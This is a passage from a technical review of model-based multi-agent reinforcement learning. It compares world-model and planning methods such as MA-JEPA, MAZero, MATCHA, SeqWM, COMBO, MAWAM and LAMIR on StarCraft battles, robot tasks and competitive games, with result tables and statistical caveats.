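On the three hard maps, none of the model-free methods won a battle in the median run. MBVD did no better, so having a world model is not enough to win on these maps. MATWM beat MARIE on nine maps, but its lead was often small compared with the variation between training runs. On one of the hard maps, MARIE won 66% of battles and MATWM won 64%, with a standard deviation of more than 26 points for each. MATWM's own win rate on one map also varied, from 86% in the main comparison to 74% in the study that removed components.

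Deihim and colleagues also tested MATWM on ten tasks with image observations. They had no other world models to compare it with, but it scored higher than four model-free methods on all ten tasks. In Pistonball, where 20 agents move pistons to push a ball, MATWM scored 92.6 after 50,000 steps, and the best model-free method scored 8.4.

Kaplowitz and colleagues compared MA-JEPA with DMAWM, MAPPO, QMIX and MAT, a model-free method that uses a transformer. They used the code each method's developers had released, trained each system up to three times per map, and measured the mean win rate over 100 test battles.

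| Map | Steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers against 1 Spine Crawler | 100,000 | 97.3% | 95.7% | 100.0% (MAPPO) |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots a side | 100,000 | 78.7% | 88.0% | 31.3% (QMIX) |
| 8 Marines a side | 100,000 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 83.0% (QMIX) |
| Mixed infantry and a healer a side | 100,000 | 91.0% | 90.0% | 20.7% (MAPPO) |
| Zealots against many Banelings | 100,000 | 95.0% | 99.5% | 77.0% (MAPPO) |
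| 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 100,000 | 74.0% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 200,000 | 78.3% | 75.3% | 0% |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings (corridor) | 400,000 | 66.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

MA-JEPA did better than every model-free method on seven of the eight maps. It matched or beat DMAWM on five, but MAPPO came first on one of those, the Spine Crawler map. MA-JEPA therefore matched or beat all the other methods on four maps, which is the number given in the paper's abstract.

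The table gives little reason to prefer MA-JEPA to DMAWM. Averaged over the eight maps, DMAWM won 85.8% of battles and MA-JEPA 84.0%. MA-JEPA led on four maps, three of them by three points or less. The fourth was the corridor map, where DMAWM's win rate had a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 44.9 points. With so few runs, a spread that wide means at least one run won fewer than a fifth of its battles. MA-JEPA's runs on that map had similar results, so its advantage there may be that it trains more reliably. Reconstruction does not seem necessary for good results on SMAC.

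The advantage over model-free methods is much larger and appears in both comparisons, but it is an advantage in sample efficiency. Ellis and colleagues note that model-free methods with longer training had already reached near-perfect win rates on most SMAC maps by 2022. Simple rules can also do well on some maps. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote a program that could see the entire map and sent the whole team to attack the nearest enemy. It won 90% of battles between teams of two Stalkers and three Zealots, slightly more than either DMAWM or MA-JEPA after 100,000 steps. It won none on the corridor map, where the blind policies also failed, so the 66% there is better evidence of learned teamwork than a higher score on an easier map.

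The two comparisons cannot be combined into one ranking because they used different budgets, averages and versions of the game. Deihim and colleagues warn that the version can affect results. Kaplowitz and colleagues did not run MAMBA, MARIE or MATWM.

### Hitting and running away

MA-JEPA did worst relative to DMAWM in the battle of three Stalkers against four Zealots. Zealots win at close range, so the Stalkers have to shoot, retreat while the Zealots chase them, and shoot again, a tactic called kiting. Some MA-JEPA training runs produced a nearly perfect solution, while others did badly. Kaplowitz and colleagues saw the same pattern in the similar battle against five Zealots.

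Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest that kiting takes longer than a rollout can cover. In the battle against five Zealots, the Stalkers have to kite for at least 100 steps, according to Samvelyan and colleagues, while MA-JEPA's imagined rollouts last five. Kaplowitz and colleagues also suspect that the latent state does not consistently capture the repeated sequence of actions.

Rollout length cannot be the whole explanation, because DMAWM imagined only four steps and won 95.7% of its battles against four Zealots. MATWM and MARIE, with 200,000 steps of experience, won about two thirds of their battles against five Zealots. Memory may matter more. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the recurrent part of QMIX's agents, each agent acted only on its current observation and could no longer learn to kite effectively. MA-JEPA's agents have a memory in h, so the problem may be what h retains. Kaplowitz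 and colleagues plan to examine the latent states for this reason.

### Partners from outside the team

In all these experiments, teammates train together and then fight together. In MA-JEPA and MATWM, they also share one world model. An agent therefore never has to work with a teammate whose behavior was not part of its training, as it would if that teammate were a person.

Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, argues that team world models often assume shared latent states or centralised imagination and so sidestep partial observability. A human partner does not share observations, goals or a policy with the agent, and may change behaviour along the way. MA-JEPA partly answers this objection because its agents act on local information alone. But its joint predictor learns from the team's own battles. If a new partner retreats where the old one always attacked, that joint action may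 be missing from the predictor's training data, and neither the actor nor the critic has trained on what follows.

Leroy-Stone proposes splitting Dreamer's random latent state into two parts, one for the environment and one for the teammate. The teammate part has to predict the teammate's next action from what the agent has observed so far. The actor and critic receive this part as an input, and imagined rollouts sample different values of it, so the policy practises with a range of plausible teammates. With a new teammate, the agent would infer the teammate part from the teammate's actions and adjust.

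MATWM also predicts teammates' actions from local information, but its predictor learns the habits of one team. Leroy-Stone's design would have to learn how partners differ, which requires training data from many kinds of partner. The two parts of the latent state may also be hard to separate, because a partner's position is part of the scene but also results from the partner's choices. Leroy-Stone plans to check the separation in simple simulated worlds, then test agents with new partners in Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game. The paper is a proposal and reports no results.

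A simpler check is possible in SMAC. Kaplowitz and colleagues trained MA-JEPA separately up to three times on each map, so researchers could put four Marines from one run on the same side as four from another and compare their win rate with the original 92%.

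## Experiments with teams that plan before acting

The agents in MAMBA, MATWM and MA-JEPA train inside a world model, but during play each one follows its policy without planning. A team that plans during play has two extra problems. There are far too many joint actions to try them all, and a plan for the whole team needs information that no single agent has. Pooling the agents' observations solves the second problem, but the team then acts like one agent with several bodies, which removes much of what makes a Dec-POMDP hard.

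### Tree search over joint actions

MuZero's search tree has a branch for every action. That works in Go, where a player has about 300 moves, but not for a team of 27 Marines, which has 10⁴² joint actions. *Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) extends MuZero to teams with a system called MAZero. At each node, MAZero samples ten joint actions, favouring those that the agents' current policies make likely, and searches only those. Each search runs 100 simulations.

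Such a small sample can miss good combinations. If the tank and the drone each attack 10% of the time, they attack together in only 1% of joint actions, because they choose independently. A sample of ten then includes that combination about one time in ten, so the team has to learn as much as possible from each good joint action that is sampled.

MAZero's model computes a separate latent state for each agent from that agent's last four observations. An attention network takes all the agents' states and actions and produces an extra input for each agent. The dynamics function combines this input with the agent's own state and action to predict its next state. Predictions of reward and value use every agent's state, but each agent's policy uses only its own state, so an agent can also act alone. When Liu and colleagues replaced this structure with one flat model of the whole team, the system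 learned to win only on the simplest maps.

MAZero also scores branches of the search differently from MuZero, which averages the returns of all the simulations that passed through a branch. Suppose four continuations of one joint action are worth 10, 6, 2 and 2, and four continuations of another are worth 6 each. The averages are 5 and 6, so MuZero would favor the second joint action, although the team could choose the continuation worth 10 after the first. MAZero's model is deterministic, so one good continuation is enough to justify a joint action. At each depth, MAZero keeps only the best quarter of the values, so here it would compare 10 with 6 and favor the first joint action.

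This optimistic backup makes the search more likely to favor a continuation whose value is overestimated. As a precaution, MAZero multiplies a value's weight by 0.8 for each step of depth, because the model's errors grow with depth. It then subtracts the value function's estimate for the current state to get the joint action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than expected.

MAZero's last change is to the policy's training target. MuZero trains its policy to copy each action's share of the search visits. When only ten of 10⁴² joint actions are sampled, those shares show which sampled action was best, but not whether any of them was good. MAZero multiplies each action's weight in the training loss by e to the power of a third of its advantage. If two joint actions have equal visits and advantages of +3 and −3, their weights are multiplied by 2.72 and 0.37, so the policy moves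 about seven times as strongly towards the better one. In a toy problem with 100 actions and samples of two, the policy learned much faster with the weighted loss than by copying visit shares.

Liu and colleagues tested MAZero on eight SMAC maps, with ten training runs on each. After the same number of steps, it won more battles than MAMBA and five model-free methods. Its lead was clearest on the map where two Colossi fight 64 Zerglings, and each Colossus has up to 70 actions to choose from. The two new techniques also helped a single agent with many actions. On a simulated walking robot with about 280,000 possible actions, they raised the score after a million steps from 4,266 to 5,189. Liu and colleagues suggested searching in a smaller action space as the next step. *MALinZero* (2025) uses low-dimensional search and compares its results with MAZero's.

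### Comparing all the open branches at once

MAZero needs few steps of experience but a lot of computing time. Its search runs on the main processor and its networks run on a graphics processor (GPU), and the two exchange data throughout the search. Moving the search to the GPU solves only part of the problem, because GPUs are fast at doing many calculations in parallel, while tree search follows one path at a time.

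Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHA*, replaced this walk with a single comparison of all the unexpanded nodes in the tree. For each such node x, MATCHA stores two numbers:

- The path prior P(x) is the product of the policy's probabilities along the path from the root to x.
- The path value V(x) is the sum of the discounted rewards along that path and the discounted value of the state at its end.

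MATCHA randomly picks the next node to expand, with probability proportional to P(x) × e^(αV(x)), where α sets how much the value V(x) counts. It then removes that node from the list and adds the node's children, whose numbers it computes directly from their parent's. It doesn't need a backup stage.

This example returns to Ana's two shots against the ball machine, with a probability of 0.5 for each shot and α = 1. In this example, the search has expanded the starting position and the position after a smash.

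| Unexpanded node | Path prior | Path value | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lob | 0.5 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3.69 | 39% |
| Smash, lob | 0.25 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 5.02 | 53% |
| Smash, smash | 0.25 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0.68 | 7% |

If the search expands the lob next, the two nodes below it have path values of 2 and 4 and weights of 1.85 and 13.65. Nodes on paths that start with a lob now have 73% of the total weight, which becomes the new probability of playing a lob. In a team, each branch is a joint action, and MATCHA samples 40 joint actions at each node.

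Ye and colleagues prove that if the model and the value function are exact, a policy that follows the paths found by this search does at least as well as the original policy. In practice neither is exact, so experiments are needed to show whether the search helps.

Training speed was measured as the number of steps of experience each system processes per second. The benchmarks were SMAX, a set of SMAC-like battles that run on a GPU, and the cooking game Overcooked.

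| Benchmark | MAZero | MATCHA | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAX | 3.54 | 63.84 | 18.0 times |
| Overcooked | 7.11 | 103.42 | 14.5 times |
| Average over all tasks | 4.73 | 77.03 | 16.3 times |

At these speeds, 100,000 steps of SMAX take MAZero almost eight hours and MATCHA 26 minutes.

Both MATCHA's GPU design and its new search speed up training. Ye and colleagues timed data collection, search on stored experience, and network updates in the battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots. Together these took 0.40 seconds per training step with MAZero, 0.09 with MATCHA's GPU design and ordinary tree search, and 0.015 with the full MATCHA system. Updating the networks is now the slowest part, so a faster search would not help much more.

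The advantage also holds in the original SMAC, which doesn't run on a GPU. In the same battle, MATCHA won close to 80% of the time after 250 minutes of training. MAZero and MAMBA had not won at all by then, and Ye and colleagues write that both methods typically need a week or longer.

MATCHA's speed did not require extra experience. Across five training runs per method, it was more sample-efficient on SMAX and Overcooked than MAZero, MAMBA and five model-free methods. The margin was especially large in Overcooked, where MAZero and MAMBA both did poorly. The third benchmark was MPE, a set of simple two-dimensional tasks in which agents spread out over landmarks or signal a target to each other. MAMBA improved faster there at first, but its final performance at best matched MATCHA's.

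Ye and colleagues suggest that MATCHA explores better because it compares all open branches directly. Ordinary tree search can overlook a promising branch when weak neighbouring branches lower the average value of their shared parent. This explanation is a hypothesis, although in their tests ordinary tree search on the GPU learned less efficiently from experience than MATCHA's search.

### What looking ahead adds during play

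MAZero uses its search both to train the policy and to choose actions during play. To separate these two uses, Liu and colleagues had each agent in trained teams follow its own policy, using only its own observations.

| Map | Win rate with search | Win rate without search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines a side | 98.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 Marines against 1 Zealot | 100% | 100% |
| Zealots against many Banelings | 95.9% | 93.8% |
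| 2 Stalkers against 1 Spine Crawler | 94.8% | 62.3% |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 90.6% | 85.5% |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 92.2% | 86.3% |

Without search, the teams kept 90% of their win rate on average. Hamrick and colleagues found almost the same figure when they removed search from a trained single-agent MuZero. MAZero therefore benefits from search mostly during training, when search supplies better targets for the policy. MATCHA uses the same kind of network and also trains its policy on search results, but Ye and colleagues did not test it without search.

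The remaining tenth does not come from planning alone, because search also pools the agents' observations. When MAZero searches during play, it combines all the agents' latent states and chooses one joint action for the team, whereas without search the agents share nothing.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-WAM*, trained a policy on recorded play, froze it, and tested it with and without planning. In both cases it received the same information, every agent's observations, and chose the joint action centrally. With planning, the policy proposes eight sequences of joint actions, and a world model predicts the total reward of each, up to eight steps ahead. The team carries out the first joint action of the best sequence and then plans again.

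Zou and colleagues ran this comparison in 30 settings, made up of simulated robots, SMAC battles and MPE tasks with recordings of different quality. Planning improved the average return in 26 of them. The mean gain was 22.0%, although one very large gain pulls this figure up. Choosing by predicted reward also beat choosing one of the eight proposals at random in 23 settings, so having eight proposals to choose from does not explain the result.

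The gains were larger when the recordings were poor and the policy had more room to improve. That may be why planning during play seems to matter more here than in MAZero, whose policy had already learned from many searches. The model also ranked sequences less reliably further ahead, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual returns of 0.81 over eight steps and 0.65 over sixteen.

When eight proposals were generated one after another, a decision took 474 milliseconds on one GPU, of which scoring with the world model took only 12. Generating the proposals in parallel made generation four to six times faster.

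### Planning one agent at a time

A team can also avoid the joint search if its members plan one after another. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeqWM, a system of this kind in which every robot has its own encoder, world model, critic and actor.

1. The first robot encodes its own observation and plans by trajectory optimisation, much as TD-MPC2 does. It samples just over 500 action sequences of three steps, refits its sampling to the best 64, and repeats this up to six times.
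2. It sends its predicted latent states and planned actions to the second robot.
3. The second robot plans in the same way, with the message as an extra input to its model, and then passes both plans on to the next robot.

When robots plan in turn, each search covers only one robot's actions, however large the team is. Planning in turn can also help the tank and the drone, which score most by attacking together and nothing if the tank attacks alone. If the tank plans first and decides to attack, the drone receives that plan, and its best reply is to attack too. But the tank must choose before it knows the drone's plan. If the tank attacks often enough during training, its model can learn that the drone will follow.

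Messages between robots can get lost or arrive late, so during training Zhao and colleagues shuffled the order of the robots and sometimes left out messages. In use, each robot takes the latest message from a cache instead of waiting for the others to finish, so the planning time per step doesn't grow with the number of robots. However, a robot may be working from a slightly old plan.

SeqWM was tested on Bi-DexHands, a benchmark with two robot hands. The tasks include throwing and catching an object, opening a bottle and taking the cap off a pen. On the tasks the paper highlights, SeqWM learned faster and reached higher returns than MARIE and three model-free methods. On three of them, it came close to its best performance within 2 to 4 million steps.

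In the Multi-Quad benchmark, simulated four-legged robots pass through a narrow gate, push a large box, or herd another robot into a target area. SeqWM quickly reached a success rate of almost 100% on the gate and herding tasks. When five robots had to pass through the gate, some slowed down in advance and let others go first.

When Zhao and colleagues removed the messages but let each robot keep planning alone, performance fell. It fell further when they removed the world model and let the robots exchange messages only about the current step. In SeqWM the actor only supplies starting points for the search, and no loss trains it to copy the finished plans. Planning can therefore improve training only through the experience it collects, so its benefit has to come mainly during play. However, none of these tests ran the trained actor without planning, a test that Liu and colleagues did run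 on MAZero.

M3W, a system by an overlapping group of researchers, keeps a model of the whole team. *Learning and Planning Multi-Agent Tasks via a MoE-based World Model* (2025) describes it as a mixture of experts, a network with several sub-networks and a router that chooses among them for each input. Similar tasks can share experts and unrelated tasks can use different ones, so one world model can serve many tasks. Zhao and colleagues count M3W among the centralised approaches, which they consider hard to use on physical robots. SeqWM needs less communication but does not address learning many tasks with one model.

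### Predicting what partners will do

In *COMBO* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024), two to four agents cook dishes or complete puzzles in a simulated 3D world. Each agent can reach only part of the scene and sees only what its own camera shows. The agents receive no messages, so they cannot tell each other their plans.

1. It combines its recent camera images into a picture of the scene from above, and an image-generating model fills in the gaps.
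2. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposes up to three actions for the agent.
3. A second version of that model, trained for the purpose, predicts the other agents' next actions from the recent pictures.
4. A video model generates what would happen if everyone carried out those actions.
5. A third version of the vision-language model estimates how many steps would then remain.

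The search repeats steps 2 to 5 up to three steps ahead and keeps the three best plans at each stage.

The video model is a diffusion model, so at each stage it estimates the noise to remove. It handles joint actions by adding up a separate correction for each agent:

ε̂ = ε(X) + ω × Σᵢ [ε(X | aᵢ) − ε(X)]

Here X is the unfinished video, ε(X) is the noise estimate without any action, ε(X | aᵢ) is the estimate given agent i's action, and ω sets how strongly the actions count. Each agent adds one term to the sum, so a model trained on four agents also worked with two or three. The sum treats the agents' effects as separable, which suits agents who each handle their own object. It suits the tank and the drone much less, because their attacks work only in combination. A second round of training on joint actions may teach the model some of these interactions, though.

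Zhang and colleagues had people check 20 generated videos for each condition. With several agents acting, 75% of COMBO's puzzle videos and all of its cooking videos showed the right actions, compared with 20% and 25% for an earlier video model.

In the main test, each agent worked for 20 episodes with each of two kinds of partner. The researchers wrote the partners' policies, so COMBO was not cooperating with copies of itself.

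| Agent in the puzzle task | Success with partner 1 | Success with partner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| COMBO | 100% | 100% |
| COMBO without predicting the partner's actions | 65% | 60% |
| Vision-language model alone | 55% | 60% |
| MAPPO | 0% | 0% |

COMBO needed about 17.5 steps per episode, compared with 15 to 16 for a planner with full knowledge of the scene and of the partner's policy. In the cooking task, COMBO succeeded in 90% of episodes with one partner and in every episode with the other.

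The benefit here comes from planning during play. COMBO solved half of the puzzles when it searched only one step ahead, and all of them with the full search. But that comparison used only five episodes with each partner, and the tests with different numbers of agents used ten. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

COMBO's planner also suffered from model exploitation. The video model sometimes predicted that an object would move straight to its goal, and the search tended to select plans in which this happened. Zhang and colleagues added a rule that keeps the old score if a predicted step improves it by a suspiciously large amount. Each decision also requires many runs of large models, which makes COMBO too slow for tasks that need a quick response.

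### Generating actions together with their consequences

*MAWAM* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the MA-WAM of Zou and colleagues, merged the policy and the world model into one network. The network takes in the camera images and joint positions of every robot in a team. It generates each robot's next 24 actions and, at the same time, the images that each robot's own cameras should record over that period. The robots carry out the first eight actions together, and the network then generates new ones from fresh images.

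Attention connects the robots' streams, so one robot's planned grasp can influence another's. MAWAM generates one future and acts on it, without comparing several as a search would. A single network processes everything, so the robots don't send messages to one another.

Fan and colleagues tested MAWAM on eight simulated tasks with two to four robot arms, with 100 episodes per task. It succeeded in 90.3% of episodes on average, compared with 83.4% for MA-VLA, the best earlier system. The largest improvement was in placing food under a lid that another arm holds open, where success rose from 59% to 78%.

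Cross-agent attention mattered most when one arm had to wait for another. Without it, success in passing a shoe along a line of four arms fell from 95% to 39%. Fan and colleagues also held one arm still for 16 steps just after it had released the shoe. The next arm delayed its start by a median of 12 steps with attention, compared with six without it. In these trials, the team succeeded in 99% of episodes with attention and 44% without it.

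Training MAWAM's team to predict its future images helped, but finishing those predictions during play had no clear benefit. When Fan and colleagues removed this training, success in the food task fell from 78% to 47%, though results on most other tasks changed little. When they kept the training but left the predicted images as noise during play, no task showed a statistically significant change. The gain therefore comes from a better training signal, as it mostly does in MAZero.

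### Trials on physical robots

Both SeqWM and MAWAM have run on physical robots. Zhao and colleagues trained SeqWM in simulation and transferred it to two four-legged robots in a room of 8 by 5 metres. The tasks were the three from Multi-Quad:

- In box pushing, the robots moved a cardboard box of about 6 kilograms, measuring 1.2 metres on each side, which one robot could not steer alone.
- At the gate, they had to pass through a doorway one metre wide, too narrow for both at once.
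- In herding, they drove a small wheeled robot into a target area.

To prepare for the transfer to physical robots, Zhao and colleagues varied starting positions and friction in simulation and added noise and delays to the sensors and controls. The physical robots behaved much like the simulated ones. At the gate, one slowed down to let the other through, and the second then moved aside to make room. The paper describes individual runs but does not report the number of trials or a success rate. Eight cameras in the room tracked the robots and objects, so the trials did not test how well the robots cooperate when each sees only part of the scene.

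In a more demanding design, Fan and colleagues had two robots, each with two arms, put a garment in a laundry bag, fold a bath towel and hand over an umbrella. Each robot had three cameras, none of which showed the whole scene, but one server received all six views and controlled both robots. The researchers ran 30 trials per task for MAWAM, for a version of it without cross-agent attention, and for three earlier systems, MA-VLA, CLS-DP and GauDP. The systems learned from recordings of people operating the robots.

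| System | Laundry bag | Towel | Umbrella | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWAM | 53.3% | 63.3% | 86.7% | 67.8% |
| MAWAM without attention | 36.7% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 52.2% |
| MA-VLA | 30.0% | 46.7% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| CLS-DP | 23.3% | 33.3% | 56.7% | 37.8% |
| GauDP | 13.3% | 23.3% | 50.0% | 28.9% |

With 30 trials, the standard error of each task's success rate is as high as nine percentage points. MAWAM folded the towel 19 times and MA-VLA 14 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average difference of 18.9 points is more convincing because it is nearly three standard errors. The 15.6-point difference that attention makes is a little over two standard errors.

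These trials include conditions that simulations often leave out, such as cloth that changes shape, sensor noise and limits on computing time. MAWAM takes 0.32 seconds to compute actions that cover 0.53 seconds of movement, so a much slower planner would leave the robots waiting. MA-VLA takes 0.065 seconds.

Both sets of trials used at most two cooperating robots, and the robots that worked together had also trained together. There was no opponent. The "sheep" in the herding task moves away from the nearest robot and speeds up as that robot gets closer. It follows a fixed rule, so it is part of the environment, like the other paddle in Pong.

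## Matches against opponents

A real opponent can choose and change strategies, unlike the "sheep" in the robots' herding task. This makes planning harder, and it also makes results harder to interpret because a score depends on the opponent.

### Measuring competitive play

The simplest measure is the head-to-head win rate. Two programs play many games, usually taking turns to go first, and researchers count the wins. A rating uses such results to place all players on one scale. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a player rated d points above an opponent should on average score

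1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 194 points corresponds to a score of 75%, and a lead of 1,000 points to 99.7%.

Exploitability measures something different, which is how much a player could lose, relative to equilibrium play, to an opponent with the best possible reply.

A strategy can have a high win rate and still be highly exploitable. Suppose that in the serving game Ana always serves left and her opponents guard the right 80% of the time. She wins 80% of the points, but her exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game, because an opponent who always guards the left would win every point. If she chose sides at random, she would win half the points against any opponent, and her exploitability would be 0. A tournament against these opponents would still rank always serving left above choosing at random.

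Ratings also hide cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, all three players have the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even game between any two of them.

Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the best reply across the whole game, which is feasible only in small games. In larger ones, researchers can freeze a program and train a new opponent against it. Whatever the new opponent gains is a lower limit on the program's exploitability, since a better opponent might gain more. Kubíček and Lisý write that trained agents that do not search during play are usually very exploitable, and they cite work in which specially trained policies beat superhuman Go programs.

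### MuZero in Go, chess and shogi

In Go, chess and shogi, the players take turns and both see the whole board, so MuZero does not need to model joint actions. One player's win is the other's loss, so one value per position is enough for both.

MuZero learned by playing against itself and received a reward only at the end of each game, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero knew the rules, so it stopped its search wherever the game ended. MuZero's search could continue past the end, so its model had to learn that nothing changes after that point.

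Schrittwieser and colleagues rated MuZero by playing it against AlphaZero, with each using 800 simulations per move. After a million training steps, MuZero equaled AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its network was smaller, with 16 processing blocks per position compared with AlphaZero's 20. One explanation they suggest is that the latent states store earlier computation, so each further step along a branch adds to the analysis.

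Longer searches are a harder test, because a learned model's errors should build up as the search goes deeper. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but in Go it still matched AlphaZero, which used the exact rules, when both had up to 10 seconds per move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues report in *MuZero* (2020), a later account of the system, that its strength in Go rose by more than 1,000 Elo points as the time per move grew from 0.1 to 50 seconds. They compare this to the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. In Atari games, however, the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, presumably because the model was less accurate.

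These results are the clearest evidence that a learned model can support deep planning against an opponent. But AlphaZero was trained in much the same way as MuZero, and a rating against it does not measure exploitability.

*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) applied MuZero to Skyjo, a card game for two to eight players. Each player starts with 12 face-down cards and tries to end with the lowest total. Haile kept MuZero's search but also trained the network to predict who will win and where each player will finish. Predicting the winner requires the latent state to retain information about the hidden cards. The agent trained against hand-written programs, its current self and, in 30% of the self-play games, earlier versions of itself.

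At its best, SkyNet won 75.3% of 1,000 games against an ordinary MuZero trained for the same number of rounds, equal to the 194-point Elo lead in the example above. It also won 72% of games against the hand-written programs, compared with 46.6% for ordinary MuZero. Early in training, however, SkyNet was weaker than ordinary MuZero.

Skyjo is a mild test of hidden information because players can't see their own face-down cards either, so they have almost nothing to conceal and little reason to bluff. SkyNet's search gives each player a single value for a latent state, which is not enough when players hide their moves.

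### LAMIR

Kubíček and Lisý designed LAMIR (Learned Abstract Model for Imperfect-information Reasoning) for games in which players hide information from each other. Their main test game is a version of Goofspiel. Each player holds cards numbered from 1 to N, and the prizes, also worth 1 to N points, come up one at a time from highest to lowest. Both players bid a card for each prize, and the higher card wins it. Neither player sees what the other bid.

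Suppose Ana wins the first prize in a game with five cards. Everyone knows that she bid more than Carla, so the public state contains ten possible pairs of bids. Ana knows her own bid, which was 2, 3, 4 or 5. Each of these bids gives her a different information set, which is the set of all histories that fit what one player has seen. Carla also has four information sets, for bids of 1 to 4.

LAMIR's model has three learned functions:

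- The representation function turns a player's information set into a latent vector.
- The dynamics function takes the latent vectors of both players and their joint action. It predicts both players' next latent vectors, the reward, and whether the game is over.
- The legal actions function predicts which actions a player can take, given that player's latent vector.

MuZero's latent state describes a position that both players see. LAMIR needs a pair of vectors because the same position looks different to Ana and to Carla, and a sound search has to work out a strategy for each of them. LAMIR trains on complete games, running the dynamics function from each position to the end with the actions the players took. It penalises errors in the predicted rewards, legal actions and end of the game, as well as the distance between the predicted latent vectors and those that the representation function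 computes from the real information sets.

A model like this would still be too large to search in a big game, so LAMIR limits the number of information sets per public state. One network turns each public state into at most L latent vectors for each player, and another assigns every real information set to one of them. In the example, a limit of two might put Ana's bids of 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in the other. The model would then represent her the same way whether she still holds the 2 or the 3. LAMIR learns the groups by clustering information sets that are alike in some chosen property, such as their legal actions.

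During play, LAMIR searches before each move:

1. It lists all pairs of latent vectors in the current public state, including those that the player knows to be false.
2. It uses the dynamics function to build a tree one step ahead, with a branch for every joint action.
3. At the end of each branch, it lets both players choose among ten ways of continuing, and a value function estimates the result of each combination. This is the method of Brown, Sandholm and Amos, which lets the opponent respond beyond the end of the search.
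4. It solves this small game with 1,000 rounds of counterfactual regret minimisation. In each round, both players shift probability towards the actions that they would have done better to choose earlier.
5. It finds the latent vector that matches the player's real information set and draws an action from the strategy for that vector.

The next search reuses values and probabilities from this one to keep successive plans consistent. With L = 20 and 15 cards, a search covers at most 20² × 15² = 90,000 positions one step ahead, each with 100 combinations of continuations. A public state in the real game can contain more than 10¹⁸ states.

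Kubíček and Lisý measured exploitability in two games small enough for an exact calculation, five-card Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo, a bidding game about pushing a wrestler off a platform. They trained LAMIR ten times for each setting. With a large enough L, it was less exploitable than RNaD trained on the same number of games. RNaD is a model-free algorithm that other researchers had used to reach human-expert level in the board game Stratego. In Oshi-Zumo, five vectors were enough, although some public states contain 625 information sets. In Goofspiel, 30 vectors were enough to represent every information set separately, and the remaining exploitability came mainly from errors in the predicted rewards.

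Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in larger versions of Goofspiel, so Kubíček and Lisý played LAMIR against separately trained copies of RNaD. The table shows LAMIR's win rates for two ways of grouping information sets.

| Grouping by | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal actions | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| RNaD's current policy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

LAMIR won in all six comparisons, but the 80% comes from one kind of grouping in one game, and the average is 63%. The published error bars are below half a percentage point, about what luck alone would produce in 100,000 matches, so they probably leave out differences between training runs. LAMIR had three training runs and RNaD had six.

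LAMIR handles only two players, and its dynamics function does not model chance events such as card deals. To play a small version of poker, it needed the real rules for dealing. Training also requires complete games from a simulator, including what each player saw. These records are easy to get in self-play but not in matches against strangers.

Grouping information sets also makes players "forget" information, and the search method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only if players forget nothing or forget in certain harmless ways. Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo meet this condition after grouping, but Stratego, Battleship and Dark Chess (chess with hidden pieces) may not.

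### Learning from many opponents

LAMIR's model learns from games in which both players use similar strategies, with random moves mixed in so that every part of the game can come up. In *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, Smith and Wellman (2023) looked for a more deliberate way to cover what opponents might do.

Smith and Wellman's Dyna-PSRO builds on an established method called PSRO (policy-space response oracles). PSRO keeps a small set of policies, plays them against each other, and records the average payoffs in a table called an empirical game. It then finds an equilibrium of that table, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against it, adds the policy to the set, and repeats. Each new policy normally has to learn the game from the start. Dyna-PSRO also trains a world model on all the games and lets each new policy learn partly from that model.

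Policies that try to beat each other produce varied data for the world model, and the model makes the next policy easier to train. Smith and Wellman tested both effects in Harvest, a game in which two players pick apples that grow back faster when more apples are left nearby. The model trained on games between two PSRO policies predicted most accurately what players would see. But these policies stripped the orchard so quickly that the data contained few examples of apples being picked, and the model identified only 26% of rewards. Adding games by a random policy made the data more varied and raised this to 37%.

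They then trained a new policy against one fixed opponent. With real experience alone, it averaged 23.0 apples. When it trained in the model first, it averaged 31.2 after the same amount of real experience. Adding a one-step search at decision time raised the average to 44.1 for the policy trained in the model, but reduced it to 10.0 for the policy trained only on real experience, probably because that policy's value function had never trained on states that the model predicts.

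The full comparison used regret, a measure related to exploitability. Regret is the sum, over all players, of the most each player could gain by switching to any other policy that either method had found. In Harvest, a regret of 5 means that these possible gains add up to five apples.

| Game | Dyna-PSRO's regret | PSRO's regret after its full run |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, simple observations | 0 after 3.2 million experiences | 5.45 at best, within 20 million |
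| Harvest, image observations | 0.89 after 5.1 million | 2.50 |
| Running With Scissors | 0.002 after 10.6 million | 0.0035 |

Each "experience" is a sequence of 20 steps. Running With Scissors is a longer version of rock-paper-scissors in which the players move around. Dyna-PSRO had lower regret in all three games, but a regret of 0 means only that neither method found a better policy, and an opponent outside the set might still do better.

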